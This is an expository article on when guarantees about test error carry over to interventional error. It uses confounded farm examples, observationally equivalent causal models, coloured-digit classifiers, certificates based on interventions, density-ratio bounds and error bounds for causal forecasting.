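# From observational to interventional error: when do training-distribution guarantees hold under intervention?

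## What is interventional error, and how does it differ from ordinary test error?

A predictor is a function that takes recorded inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a guess at an outcome, such as the probability of heart failure. Its test error is the average size of its mistakes on new cases from the same source as its training data. Its interventional error is the average size of its mistakes when somebody sets the inputs, for example by prescribing a drug or cutting a price. A predictor can have a small test error and a large interventional error. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that explains why a rule fitted to old cases works on new ones, gives guarantees about test error that assume old and new cases arise in the same way, but an intervention changes how cases arise.

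People run into the difference between the two kinds of error when they plan with a forecasting tool. Some recent time series models accept a future path for something the user controls, such as a price schedule. A planner can enter two schedules and treat the difference between the forecasts as the effect of switching. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, audited four such models, all trained on observational data, meaning records of systems that nobody was experimenting on. In simulations where Bai knew the true effect, the forecast differences from all four models mixed that effect with non-causal association between the control and the outcome.

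### The ordinary guarantee

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and each rule marks off part of the square as "good". The shopper has bought and tasted n mangoes. A loss function L measures how wrong each guess is. For yes-or-no outcomes the loss is usually 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one; for numerical outcomes it is often the squared difference between guess and truth. A rule's average loss on the tasted mangoes is its training error, or empirical risk.

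What matters to the shopper is the expected loss on mangoes still to come. Write p(x, y) for the observational distribution, the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y when nobody interferes. The observational risk of a predictor f is its expected loss under that distribution:

R_obs(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx

Nobody can compute this integral, because nobody knows p, so the training error has to stand in for it. The difference between the two, observational risk minus training error, is the sampling gap. (Sterkenburg and colleagues call its absolute size the generalisation gap.)

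The sampling gap can be large because infinitely many rules fit any finite sample perfectly but disagree everywhere else. A learner therefore chooses from a restricted set of functions, called the hypothesis class, such as all rules that divide the square with one straight line. The capacity of a class is how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary data. A standard measure of capacity is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3.

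Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the resulting bound for yes-or-no outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training cases, every function f in a class of VC dimension h satisfies

R_obs(f) ≤ training error of f + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n )

For straight lines and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.16 at n = 1,000 and about 0.02 at n = 100,000. A line that misjudges 5% of 100,000 mangoes will, with 95% confidence, misjudge no more than about 7% of all the mangoes that market sells. With h = 500 and n = 1,000, the term is 1.09, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that modern neural networks also have hypothesis classes so large that the classical bounds become vacuous, although the networks predict well.

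That looseness is a problem for the theory, but a developer can avoid it by holding back some of the data and measuring the observational risk on it. Both the bound and the held-out test, however, require training cases and future cases to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Where that condition fails, "all bets are off", as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen put it.

### Observing an input and setting it

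A distribution describes which values occur together. Predicting the effect of an intervention also requires knowing how those values are generated, which a structural causal model specifies. The model has one assignment for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term.

Take a farmer who spreads more fertiliser on fields with better soil and keeps no record of the soil. Let z be soil quality, x the amount of fertiliser and y the yield, each measured as a departure from its average. Let z and the noise ε be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let the assignments be

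x := z
y := x + z + ε

An extra unit of fertiliser (x) adds one unit of yield (y), and so does an extra unit of soil quality (z). Soil quality is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of the input and the outcome. Because x equals z in every field, the recorded data follow y = 2x + ε. Yield rises by 2 for each extra unit of fertiliser, but fertiliser causes only half of that increase.

An intervention, written do(x = x₀), replaces the assignment for x with the constant x₀ and leaves the other assignments unchanged. In the causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, this removes every arrow into x. If an inspector sets the dose to x₀, the yield becomes x₀ + z + ε, where z is whatever the soil happens to be, and one more unit of fertiliser now raises the yield by one unit.

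Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their primer on causal inference, distinguish conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on x restricts attention to the cases in which x took a certain value and leaves the system unchanged, while intervening changes the system. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so low sales are a sign of low crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate. Data with the same shape can also come from systems that respond differently to intervention. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. Switching off gene A weakens the trait because gene A causes it, but switching off gene B has no effect because gene B and the trait only share a common cause.

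When the confounder is on record, the adjustment formula recovers the effect of an intervention from observational data:

p(y|do(x)) = ∫ p(y|x, z) p(z) dz

The derivation by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell requires three facts about erasing the arrow from z to x. The distribution of z stays the same, because whatever produces z is untouched, and so does the way y responds to x and z. Also, x and z become independent, so each value of z is weighted by p(z), its frequency in the whole population. The ordinary conditional distribution p(y|x) has the same form, but weights each value of z by p(z|x), its frequency among the cases with that x.

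The change of weights can reverse a conclusion. The chapter's drug example has 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women, and half of the 700 took the drug. Men recovered in 93% of cases with it and 87% without, and women in 73% and 69%, so the drug helped both sexes. But only 87 of the 350 people who took it were men, and men recovered more often either way, so the raw recovery rates are 78% with the drug and 83% without. Weighting each sex's recovery rate by its share of all 700 patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without.

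*Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) sets out the formula's conditions. Apart from the recorded confounders, nothing may link the choice of treatment to how a person would fare under it. Every treatment value must also occur with positive probability at every value of the confounders, a condition called overlap or positivity. The farm fails the overlap condition completely. No field has poor soil and plenty of fertiliser, for example, so even a farmer who had kept soil records could not estimate p(y|x, z) where z differs from x, and the formula needs those values. The formula is still true of the farm, and anyone who knows the assignments can apply it. Averaging over all soils, y given do(x) has mean x and variance 2. Given an observed x, the soil is certain to be z = x, and y has mean 2x and variance 1.

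Even without a common cause, p(y|do(x)) and p(y|x) can differ when the outcome causes the input. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are correlated, but people want the rucksack because they own a laptop, so the recommendation gets the causal direction backwards. Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2021) assume in *Causal Forecasting* that the input is not an effect of the outcome. Under that assumption, p(y|do(x)) and p(y|x) coincide if the input and outcome also have no common cause.

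### Interventional risk and the two gaps

Interventional risk is the expected loss when inputs keep their observational frequencies and outcomes follow the interventional distribution:

R_int(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) p(y|do(x)) p(x) dy dx

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) and *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues, 2022) both use this definition. It differs from observational risk only in replacing p(y|x) with p(y|do(x)). Keeping p(x) is a choice, because interventions could set x to any value and so shift the inputs arbitrarily far. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues take the observational frequencies as the natural case. On the farm, this would mean randomly reassigning the year's fertiliser doses among the fields.

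Subtracting observational risk from interventional risk gives the causal gap, and the whole error then splits exactly:

interventional risk = training error + sampling gap + causal gap

On the farm, a predictor bx makes the mistake y − bx, and its risk under squared loss is the expected square of that mistake. In the observational data the mistake equals (2 − b)x + ε, so the observational risk is (2 − b)² + 1. After the lottery, z is independent of x and the mistake is (1 − b)x + z + ε, so the interventional risk is (1 − b)² + 2.

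| Predictor | Observational risk | Interventional risk | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always guess the average yield) | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| x (the causal effect) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5x | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2x (best observational predictor) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The predictor 2x has the lowest possible test error, but after the lottery it does no better than guessing the average yield for every field. Its risk rises from 1 to 3 for two reasons. One unit of the increase is unavoidable because the dose no longer carries information about the soil, so even the best predictor under intervention, x, has a risk of 2. The other unit comes from using the wrong slope, 2 instead of 1. The top row shows that the causal gap can also be negative, because a predictor that ignores fertiliser does worse on the farmer's own records than after the lottery.

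Now let the learner fit b by least squares to n fields. The average results follow from standard formulas for regression with normal inputs.

| Fields n | Training error | Sampling gap | Causal gap | Interventional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.917 | 0.183 | 2 | 3.100 |
| 102 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 2 | 3.010 |
| 1,002 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 2 | 3.001 |

With more data, the sampling gap nearly disappears, as expected from learning theory, but the causal gap stays at 2. The fitted slope converges to 2, not 1. A held-out test would confirm this choice, because 2x is the better predictor on the farmer's records.

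Bai states more generally that a predictor that minimises squared loss on observational data returns the average outcome among cases with the given inputs. The difference between two of its predictions is therefore the causal effect plus a confounding term, which vanishes if the other variables it uses block every path from input to outcome through a common cause. If nothing blocks those paths, more records of the same kind do not remove the term, and a perfect test score does not rule it out. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which ink hue tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures but disagreed with the digits' actual shapes on 26% of edits to a single digit.

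### Two bounds of the same form

Janzing sets the ordinary guarantee beside a causal one with the same outline. For all f in a hypothesis class F, with high probability,

statistical bound: R_obs(f) ≤ training error of f + C(F, n)

causal bound: R_int(f) ≤ R_obs(f) + C′(F)

The capacity term C bounds the sampling gap and shrinks as n grows. The capacity term C′ bounds the causal gap and does not depend on n, because the observational risk on the right-hand side is already defined over the full distribution. Proving the causal bound requires assumptions about the confounder, and the statistical bound does not help. In the farm example, a causal bound that holds for every slope between 0 and 2 must have C′ of at least 2, however many fields the farmer records. Janzing proves a causal bound of this form for one model of hidden confounding.

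*Causal Forecasting* combines the two steps and studies when interventional risk is at most the training error plus a single term C(F, n). This bound would be the most useful in practice because training error is the only quantity in the chain that a developer can always compute. The developer could instead average the loss over a sample of interventions, but such a sample is usually unavailable.

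A guarantee about test error can fail under intervention because of hidden confounding, as on the farm. It can also fail because the person acting sets some inputs more often than they used to occur, which can increase the share of cases where the predictor is weak. This is covariate shift, provided the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way. Finally, the intervention may set inputs outside the range of the training data, or in combinations that never occurred there. For example, if yesterday's value and the previous day's have always been nearly equal, a forecaster has no data on cases where they were far apart.

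## Can more observational data or a simpler model class close the gap on their own?

Neither more observational data nor a simpler model class can close the gap on its own. The farm's causal gap stayed at 2 however many fields the farmer recorded, and no method of analysing those records is guaranteed to shrink it. The proof requires two causal models that produce the same observational distribution (they are observationally equivalent) but respond differently to interventions.

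### Two farms with the same records

On both farms below, the dose still equals the soil quality and ε is the same noise as before, but the yield arises differently.

Farm A: x := z, y := 2x + ε
Farm B: x := z, y := 2z + ε

Only fertiliser raises the yield on farm A, and only soil raises it on farm B. Since x equals z in every field, the records from both farms follow y = 2x + ε, as they did on the original farm, where fertiliser and soil each contributed half. If an inspector raises every dose by one unit, the average yield rises by 2 on farm A and does not change on farm B.

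Suppose a learner receives n records from one of the two farms, without knowing which, and has to estimate the effect of one more unit of fertiliser.

1. Any given set of records is exactly as probable on farm A as on farm B.
2. The learner's estimate b depends only on the records, and perhaps on some coin flips, so b has the same distribution on both farms.
3. The error is |b − 2| on farm A and |b| on farm B. Whatever b is, these two numbers add up to at least 2.
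4. The expected errors on the two farms therefore also add up to at least 2, so on one of the farms the expected error is 1 or more.

The argument doesn't depend on the sample size n or the learner's method. It applies to any two observationally equivalent models, and every learner errs on at least one of them by at least half the distance between the two. The estimate b = 1 limits the error to 1 on both farms. It is also correct for the original farm, but the records give no reason to prefer it to 0 or 2.

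Soil records would help only if the dose also varied for reasons unrelated to the soil. Let x := z + η, where η is another independent standard normal variable, and keep y := x + z + ε. The doses and yields then have the same joint distribution as on a farm where soil has no effect and y := 1.5x + ε′, with noise ε′ of variance 1.5, so the farmer cannot tell the two farms apart without soil records. With them, the farmer can compare fields with equal soil and different doses and will find the true effect of 1. The ambiguity can therefore come from an unrecorded variable or from combinations of values that never occur, and more records of the same kind do not resolve it in either case.

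### The observational floor

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version for systems of on–off variables. They start from the set V of all candidate causal models that fit the training data without error. The distance between two candidates is the share of allowed interventions on which they give different answers, and a learner's interventional risk is the distance between the candidate it picks and the real system. (This risk averages over a list of interventions, whereas R_int averages over the observational frequencies of x.) Their "observational floor" theorem holds for every learner that has only observational data:

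worst expected interventional risk, if any member of V may be the real system ≥ ½ × largest distance between two members of V

The proof follows the four steps above, with the triangle inequality in place of the sum in step 3.

The right-hand side depends on the data only through which configurations of values have occurred. Each mechanism in such a system is a table with one row for every combination of its direct causes. A row missing from the data can hold either 0 or 1 without changing the fit, so k missing rows leave 2ᵏ candidates. Some rows are missing only because their combination is rare, and a larger sample will fill them in. Others are for combinations that have probability zero without intervention, so they stay empty at any sample size. For example, a large enough database will include pregnant patients who took a drug that doctors give to one pregnant patient in 50,000, but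 it won't include any who took a drug that doctors never give during pregnancy.

### Coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this with their digit classifiers. Each image shows three handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. The ink ranges from green (hue 0) to red (hue 1). In the observed images, every large digit has a hue of at least 0.75 and every small digit has a hue of at most 0.25, so a small red digit never occurs.

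Two rules therefore give the correct label on every observed image. One uses the digits' shapes, and the other applies the same pointer logic to their hues, counting a digit as large if its hue is 0.5 or more. The experimenters tested plain convolutional classifiers on new images of the observed kind and on edited images in which one digit had a new hue or had been swapped for a digit of the other size.

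With 300 training images, the networks already made no errors on new images of the observed kind, but they disagreed with the shape-based label on 26% of edited images. Training on 60,000 images did not reduce that disagreement. The shape and hue rules disagree on 26.6% of the edits, so the networks had in effect learned the hue rule. This counts as an error only because the experimenters chose shape as the true rule. If they had chosen hue, the training images and labels could have been the same, and the same networks would have been right.

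The experimenters repeated the training with a small share of digits in random ink, so that mismatched digits occurred. The table shows the disagreement with the shape rule on edited images.

| Training images | Hue always matches size | 1% of digits have a random hue | 10% of digits have a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
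| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

More data helps in the two right-hand columns because the combinations missing from the left-hand column do occur there, though rarely. It helps slowly at 1%, where a network can ignore the few mismatched digits with almost no loss in accuracy. More data doesn't help in the left-hand column because those combinations never occur.

Cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, cannot detect the problem. Every part comes from the same source, so none contains a small red digit, and a network that classifies by hue gets the same score as one that classifies by shape. Held-out accuracy can even be higher for the network that uses hue. In a related experiment on specially built networks, those that classified by hue scored 100.0% on ordinary images, while those that could not rely on ink colour, because it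 was random on half of their training digits, scored 98.7%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the practical form of this problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. A larger sample may separate predictors that differ only on rare cases, but no amount of data from the same source can separate predictors that differ only on cases the source never produces.

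### Choosing interventions until the candidates agree

Khanzadeh and colleagues propose using interventions to rule out candidate models. Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection, starts with all candidate models that fit the data. It repeatedly finds the lowest-cost allowed intervention for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out on the real system, and removes every candidate whose prediction was wrong. It stops when no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

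The procedure then certifies that every remaining candidate predicts the real system correctly for all interventions within the limit. If the true model was on the list at the start, no result can rule it out, so it remains at the end. Since the remaining candidates all agree with one another, they also agree with the true model, even if we don't know which one it is.

The "real system" in the experiments was itself a trained network, and the experiments tested what it responded to. A certificate covers how the network will react to edits, but not whether its labels are right. The cost of an edit was the change in hue, plus 1 for swapping a digit. With a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. Random trials of allowed interventions had a total cost of 33.9 by the time they met the same stopping test. Doubling the limit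 to 1 raised the procedure's average to 37.6 interventions.

In a simpler version, with ink that was either pure red or pure green, the observed images left six table rows empty, so 64 candidates remained. Each intervention gave a yes-or-no answer, which at best halves the list, so separating all 64 takes at least six interventions. The procedure never needed more than six to certify every edit of up to two features of an image, while 5,000 ordinary images ruled out none of the 64 candidates.

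The certificate depends on the true model being on the list of candidates. The list included it for 96% of the images in the main experiment, and in all 1,728 runs on those images the certificate held to within 0.05 in the network's output probability. For the other 4%, the candidates' ranges missed some feature of a digit, and 12% of the certificates were invalid.

The failure can be much worse when all the candidates share the same error. The experimenters built three "bypass" networks, each with an internal unit that appeared to register the pointer digit, although the network's output depended on a second, separate reading of the pointer. In every candidate, the output depended on the first unit instead. Because the candidates agreed on this, nothing prompted the procedure to test it. When the allowed interventions included setting the first unit directly and the cost limit was 1, 97%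 of the runs ended in a void certificate.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check with randomly chosen interventions. Twenty such checks refuted only 69% of the void certificates. By their formula, it takes about 60 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching a set of candidates that is wrong on 5% of the allowed interventions.

### How common the problem is

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that the problem seen with farms A and B and the coloured digits is nearly universal. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions into three layers. Associational questions are about what goes with what, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Interventional questions are about what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache.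 Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that ended the headache.

Answers in a higher layer of the causal hierarchy determine the answers below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as projection, in which the counterfactual distributions determine the interventional ones, and the observational distribution is the special case of an intervention that changes nothing. But the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower layer do not determine the answers in a higher one. "Almost all" means that the exceptions together have measure zero.

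The theorem concerns each layer as a whole, so it implies that at least one interventional question stays open, but the data combined with causal knowledge may still determine a particular effect. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the disagreement, which could be too small to matter for a given decision.

A more flexible learner does not close the gap. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) studies causal models whose mechanisms are neural networks. For almost any true model, there is a network-based model that matches its observational distribution perfectly but gives different answers under intervention. If someone supplies a causal diagram as an extra constraint, the two models may agree on interventions under some conditions.

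*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures, in bits, how much observational data can leave open. One construction has a fair coin flip as its root variable, a first layer of m variables that copy the root, and a second layer of m variables. Each second-layer variable is 1 only if the root and all the first-layer variables connected to it are 1. Without intervention, all 2m + 1 variables have the same value, whatever the connections between the layers. The observational distribution is therefore very simple, with all zeros half the time and all ones the other half.

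There are m² possible connections, so 2^(m²) models share this distribution. For m = 10, that is about 10³⁰ models of just 21 on–off variables. Setting a first-layer variable to 0 forces the second-layer variables connected to it to 0 and leaves the others as coin flips. If we know the exact distribution each intervention produces, m such interventions reveal every connection. If the connections are random, a learner with only observational data has at most a 1 in 2^(m²) chance of getting all the intervention answers right, at any sample size.

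The construction is extreme, since few real systems have 21 variables that never differ. Emadi also proves that the missing information shrinks to a constant number of bits when the causal graph is known, the noise terms are independent and every state has positive probability. With hidden common causes, the missing information can still grow in proportion to the number of variables, even when the graph of the observed variables is known.

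### What a small hypothesis class contributes

Emadi's example also shows that the simplest model that fits the data can be wrong about interventions. In the example, that model has no connections between the two layers. It matches the data perfectly, but its predictions about interventions are wrong unless the layers really are unconnected.

In statistical learning theory, a small hypothesis class limits the sampling gap. Its effect on the causal gap depends on which functions it contains. On the original farm, for example, one class could contain only the predictor x and another only 2x. The learner has nothing to fit in either class, so the average sampling gap is zero for both, but the causal gap is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. No measure of capacity can distinguish these classes, because each has exactly one member.

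A restriction therefore helps only if it excludes the wrong causal model and keeps a good one. The farmer's records give no reason to exclude 2x, since it fits them best. Justifying a slope limit of 1 takes knowledge from outside the records, such as a trial at another farm.

The coloured digits allow a more practical version. The experimenters drew each digit by splitting its grey levels between the red and green channels, so adding the two channels gives back the original grey digit. A developer could train a network on these sums alone. That network could not use hue, so it would avoid the 26% disagreement on edited images if shape determines the label, but would have about that much disagreement if hue does. The grey-only network and one that uses hue would both score perfectly on the 60,000 images, so the decision to discard colour rests on an assumption about what causes the label.

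The same trade-off applies to the certificates. A shorter list of candidates takes fewer interventions to settle, but the bypass networks illustrate the problem with a list that is short because it excludes the truth. Janzing's causal bound is tighter for small classes, but it relies on a different kind of assumption, about how the hidden confounder comes to be correlated with the inputs.

### Is ordinary probability enough?

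Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position* that standard probabilistic modelling can answer causal questions without Pearl's do-notation. The modeller writes down one joint distribution that covers both the situation that produced the data and the situation after the intervention. Their argument contradicts the claim in many papers that causal questions lie beyond the reach of statistics.

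Their example is a survey on aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. With the parameters from one of their illustrations, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer, although doubling anyone's dose would halve the expected duration. A model that only predicts duration from dose would get the sign of the effect wrong.

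Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead model two worlds side by side. Let z be the initial severity, t the dose and y the duration, with p for distributions in the observed world and q for those in the world after the intervention. They assume that

q(y|t, z) = p(y|t, z) and q(z) = p(z)

and that the new dose does not depend on severity. These are the three conditions behind the adjustment formula, and from there ordinary probability theory gives the right answer.

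The method is sound, but it assumes the two equations that link the regimes. A survey of people who chose their own doses cannot show that duration would depend on dose and severity in the same way if someone else set the dose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give cases where a careless version of the assumption fails. For instance, fever may lead people to take more aspirin and may also be a sign of a type of headache that responds differently to aspirin. If the survey did not ask about fever, the model's estimate of the dose's effect will include the influence of fever. If z includes something that aspirin itself changes, such as the level of prostaglandins in the body, then holding q(z) fixed removes part of the drug's effect.

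They also agree that observed data cannot determine the causal structure. Severity, dose and duration have six possible causal orders, and each order can fit any joint distribution of the three. In some orders changing the dose changes the duration, and in others it does not. No test on the observed data can identify the right order, even with infinitely many cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, a critic of Pearl's framework whom they cite, accepts that "data analysis alone cannot solve any causal problems". The remaining dispute is mostly over whether the word "statistical" should cover only claims about the observed distribution or also models that extend beyond it.

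For the two farms, the probabilistic approach has the practical advantage that its estimate includes the uncertainty about which farm produced the data. A modeller who starts by giving farms A and B equal probability will still give them equal probability after a million records, because every record is equally likely on both. The estimated effect of fertiliser is then 1, with a standard deviation of 1 that never shrinks. Least squares applied to 1,002 fields gives an estimate of about 2 with a standard error of about 0.03, which covers only the sampling error. The probabilistic estimate still depends on the starting probabilities, however, so a modeller who starts at nine to one in favour of farm A will end at nine to one.

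## If there is no hidden common cause, is low training-distribution error enough?

On the earlier farms, the records could not separate the effect of fertiliser from that of soil. Suppose now that the recorded inputs include every common cause of the inputs and the outcome, and that the outcome does not affect the inputs. Even then, low error on the training distribution is enough only if people set the inputs in the combinations that occurred in the training data, and about as often.

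Let x stand for all the recorded inputs together. The outcome follows an assignment y := g(x, ε), and the noise ε is independent of x because nothing links the two. Among the cases where x happened to equal x₀, the outcome is g(x₀, ε) with the usual noise. If somebody sets x to x₀, the outcome is again g(x₀, ε) with the usual noise. Therefore

p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x)

If the intervention also leaves p(x) unchanged, every predictor's interventional risk equals its observational risk, and the causal gap is zero. But intervening on one input usually changes how often different combinations of inputs occur. When a farmer who gave more fertiliser to better soil starts assigning the same doses by lottery, each dose and each soil quality stays as common as before, but good soil with little fertiliser becomes much more common. The problem is then covariate shift.

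The predictor must also use the recorded common causes correctly, and some pretrained forecasters do not. Bai built pairs of simulated systems in which the control and outcome had matching observational distributions but the control's effect differed. Bai then gave each forecaster the past and future values of the confounder, which makes the effects identifiable. Least squares recovered 100% of the difference between the paired effects, while the forecasting models Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 recovered 75% and 34%.

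### The density-ratio bound

Write p(x) for the inputs' distribution in the training data and q(x) for their distribution after the intervention. Let f*(x) be the average outcome at x, which is the best possible prediction under squared loss. A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus that of f*, which works out as the average squared distance between f and f*. Then

excess risk under q = ∫ (f(x) − f*(x))² q(x) dx
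= ∫ (f(x) − f*(x))² [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx
≤ D × excess risk under p

where D is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The argument needs only the average outcome at each x to stay the same, a weaker condition than an unchanged p(y|x), as *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) points out.

Suppose a shop halved its prices on 1% of the days in its records and plans to do so on 20% of future days. Then D is 20, and a sales predictor with an excess risk of 0.01 on the recorded mix of days has an excess risk of at most 0.2 on the planned mix. It reaches 0.2 if all its errors fall on the half-price days. If the shop plans a discount it has never offered, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

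### Two inputs that moved together

D can be infinite even when every combination of inputs is possible. Suppose the farm still has the assignment y := x + z + ε, but the farmer now records the soil quality z and chooses doses x that follow it closely. Both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The true slopes are both 1, but a predictor gives fertiliser a slope of 1.707 and soil a slope of 0.293. The slope errors are 0.707 and −0.707, so the predictor's error, apart from the noise, is 0.707(x − z).

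In the records, x and z are nearly equal. The variance of x − z is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so the excess risk is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Once a lottery sets the doses, the variance of x − z is 2 and the excess risk is 1.0, a hundred times as large.

The condition number κ summarises this weakness in the records. It is the largest variance of the inputs along any direction divided by the smallest. Here the variance is 1.99 in the direction where fertiliser and soil rise together and 0.01 in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so κ is 199. The records contain very little information about the second direction, which the lottery makes as common as the first.

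If the inputs are normally distributed, D is infinite because large mismatches between dose and soil are vastly rarer in the records than after the lottery. The density-ratio bound is then useless, but if we know that the outcome is linear in the inputs, we can still guarantee that a linear predictor's excess risk grows by at most a factor of 100.

### Forecasting

Similar correlations are common in time series, where the inputs are a series' own recent values. In *Causal Forecasting*, Vankadara and colleagues study autoregressive models, which compute each value as a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. With one series and two earlier values, the model is

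x_t = a₁x_{t−1} + a₂x_{t−2} + ε_t

They assume that there are no hidden common causes and, for models with several series, that no series affects another within the same time step. The intervention sets one past value to a random draw from its usual distribution, whatever the neighbouring values are. If a forecaster uses the weights â₁ and â₂ and somebody sets the latest value, x_{t−1}, the errors in predicting the next value differ by

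|causal error − statistical error| = 2 |(a₁ − â₁)(a₂ − â₂) γ₁|

where γ₁ is the covariance of neighbouring values. The gap vanishes if the forecaster has the right weight for the value that somebody sets, or if neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

For example, let a₁ = 0.495 and a₂ = 0.5, and scale the series to variance 1. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.99, and the noise has a variance of 0.015, which is the lowest achievable error. A forecaster that repeats the latest value has an error of 0.020, and so does one that repeats the value before it. If somebody sets the latest value at random, their errors rise to 0.52 and 0.51, compared with 0.51 for always guessing the average.

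Vankadara and colleagues prove a general bound for models with any number of series and lags:

|causal error − statistical error| ≤ (2κ − 1) × (statistical error − σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, so the last factor is the excess statistical risk. κ is the condition number of Σ, the autocovariance matrix of the past values. The proof for one series has three steps. Let e be the vector of errors in the weights, and let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. These eigenvalues are variances, and their ratio λ_max/λ_min is κ.

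1. The excess statistical risk is eᵀΣe, which is at least λ_min|e|².
2. The excess causal risk is eᵀΓe, where Γ is Σ with the covariances between the chosen value and all the others replaced by zero. The largest eigenvalue of Γ is at most 2λ_max.
3. The two risks therefore differ by at most (2λ_max − λ_min)|e|². By step 1, this is at most 2κ − 1 times the excess statistical risk.

With κ = 199, the bound on the gap is 397 times the excess statistical risk. For two lags and weight errors of equal size and opposite sign, the gap is exactly (κ − 1)/2 = 99 times that risk, so the bound is about four times too large.

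The bound weakens as the process nears instability. In a stable process, the effect of a shock fades. Near instability, it fades so slowly that successive values become almost equal, λ_min approaches zero and κ grows without limit. Vankadara and colleagues also bound the gap in terms of r, the share of a shock's slowest-fading part that remains after each step. That bound contains the factor 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.3 at r = 0.5 and 50 at r = 0.99. The bound can be much larger than the actual gap. If only the latest value affects the next one, and the fitted model gives earlier values almost no weight, the gap is close to zero even near instability.

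Adding a small amount to the latest value is also safer than replacing it with a fresh draw. Adding α preserves the correlations, and the gap is exactly (a₁ − â₁)²α². For the forecaster that repeats the latest value, adding 0.1 raises the error by only 0.003, but adding 1 raises it by 0.26.

### The finite-sample theorem and the experiments

Vankadara and colleagues then replace the statistical error with the training error. For squared loss capped at M, with high probability, every model in the class satisfies

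causal error ≤ 2κ × [training error + Rademacher complexity + 3M√(ln(4/α)/(2μ))]

The Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of the function class by how well its functions can match random plus and minus signs. Because neighbouring observations are dependent, the proof cuts the series into 2μ blocks, and μ replaces the sample size. α is slightly smaller than the allowed failure probability, to account for the dependence that remains between blocks.

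The last two terms shrink with more data, but the factor 2κ also multiplies the noise that remains in the training error. In the example series, this product is 398 × 0.015, or about 6, which is more than ten times the error of always guessing the average, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that series at any sample size. The bound with 2κ − 1 is more informative because that factor multiplies only the excess risk, which can go to zero.

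In simulations, they drew 10,000 random stationary processes for each setting and fitted each by least squares to 100 time steps. The causal error was often several times the statistical error. The largest gaps between the two grew with κ as the theory predicts, up to a constant factor. For processes with five lags and a noise variance of 1, fitted by ridge regression, the average gap was 13.28 with 10 time steps of training data, 0.48 with 100 and 0.18 with 1,000. The standard deviation with 10 time steps was 265, so a few processes account for most of the average there.

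They also tested neural forecasters on real series, where nobody knows the true result of an intervention. They replaced the last value before the forecast with one from another series or from an earlier time, then compared the forecasts of two trained copies of the same architecture. In an example from the Traffic dataset, which records freeway lane occupancy in the San Francisco Bay Area, the forecasts of two DeepAR models (recurrent neural networks) differed more after the replacement than in ordinary forecasting. They cannot both be right, so at least one model makes a notable error under the intervention. Similar forecasts would be weaker evidence about accuracy, since both models can make the same error.

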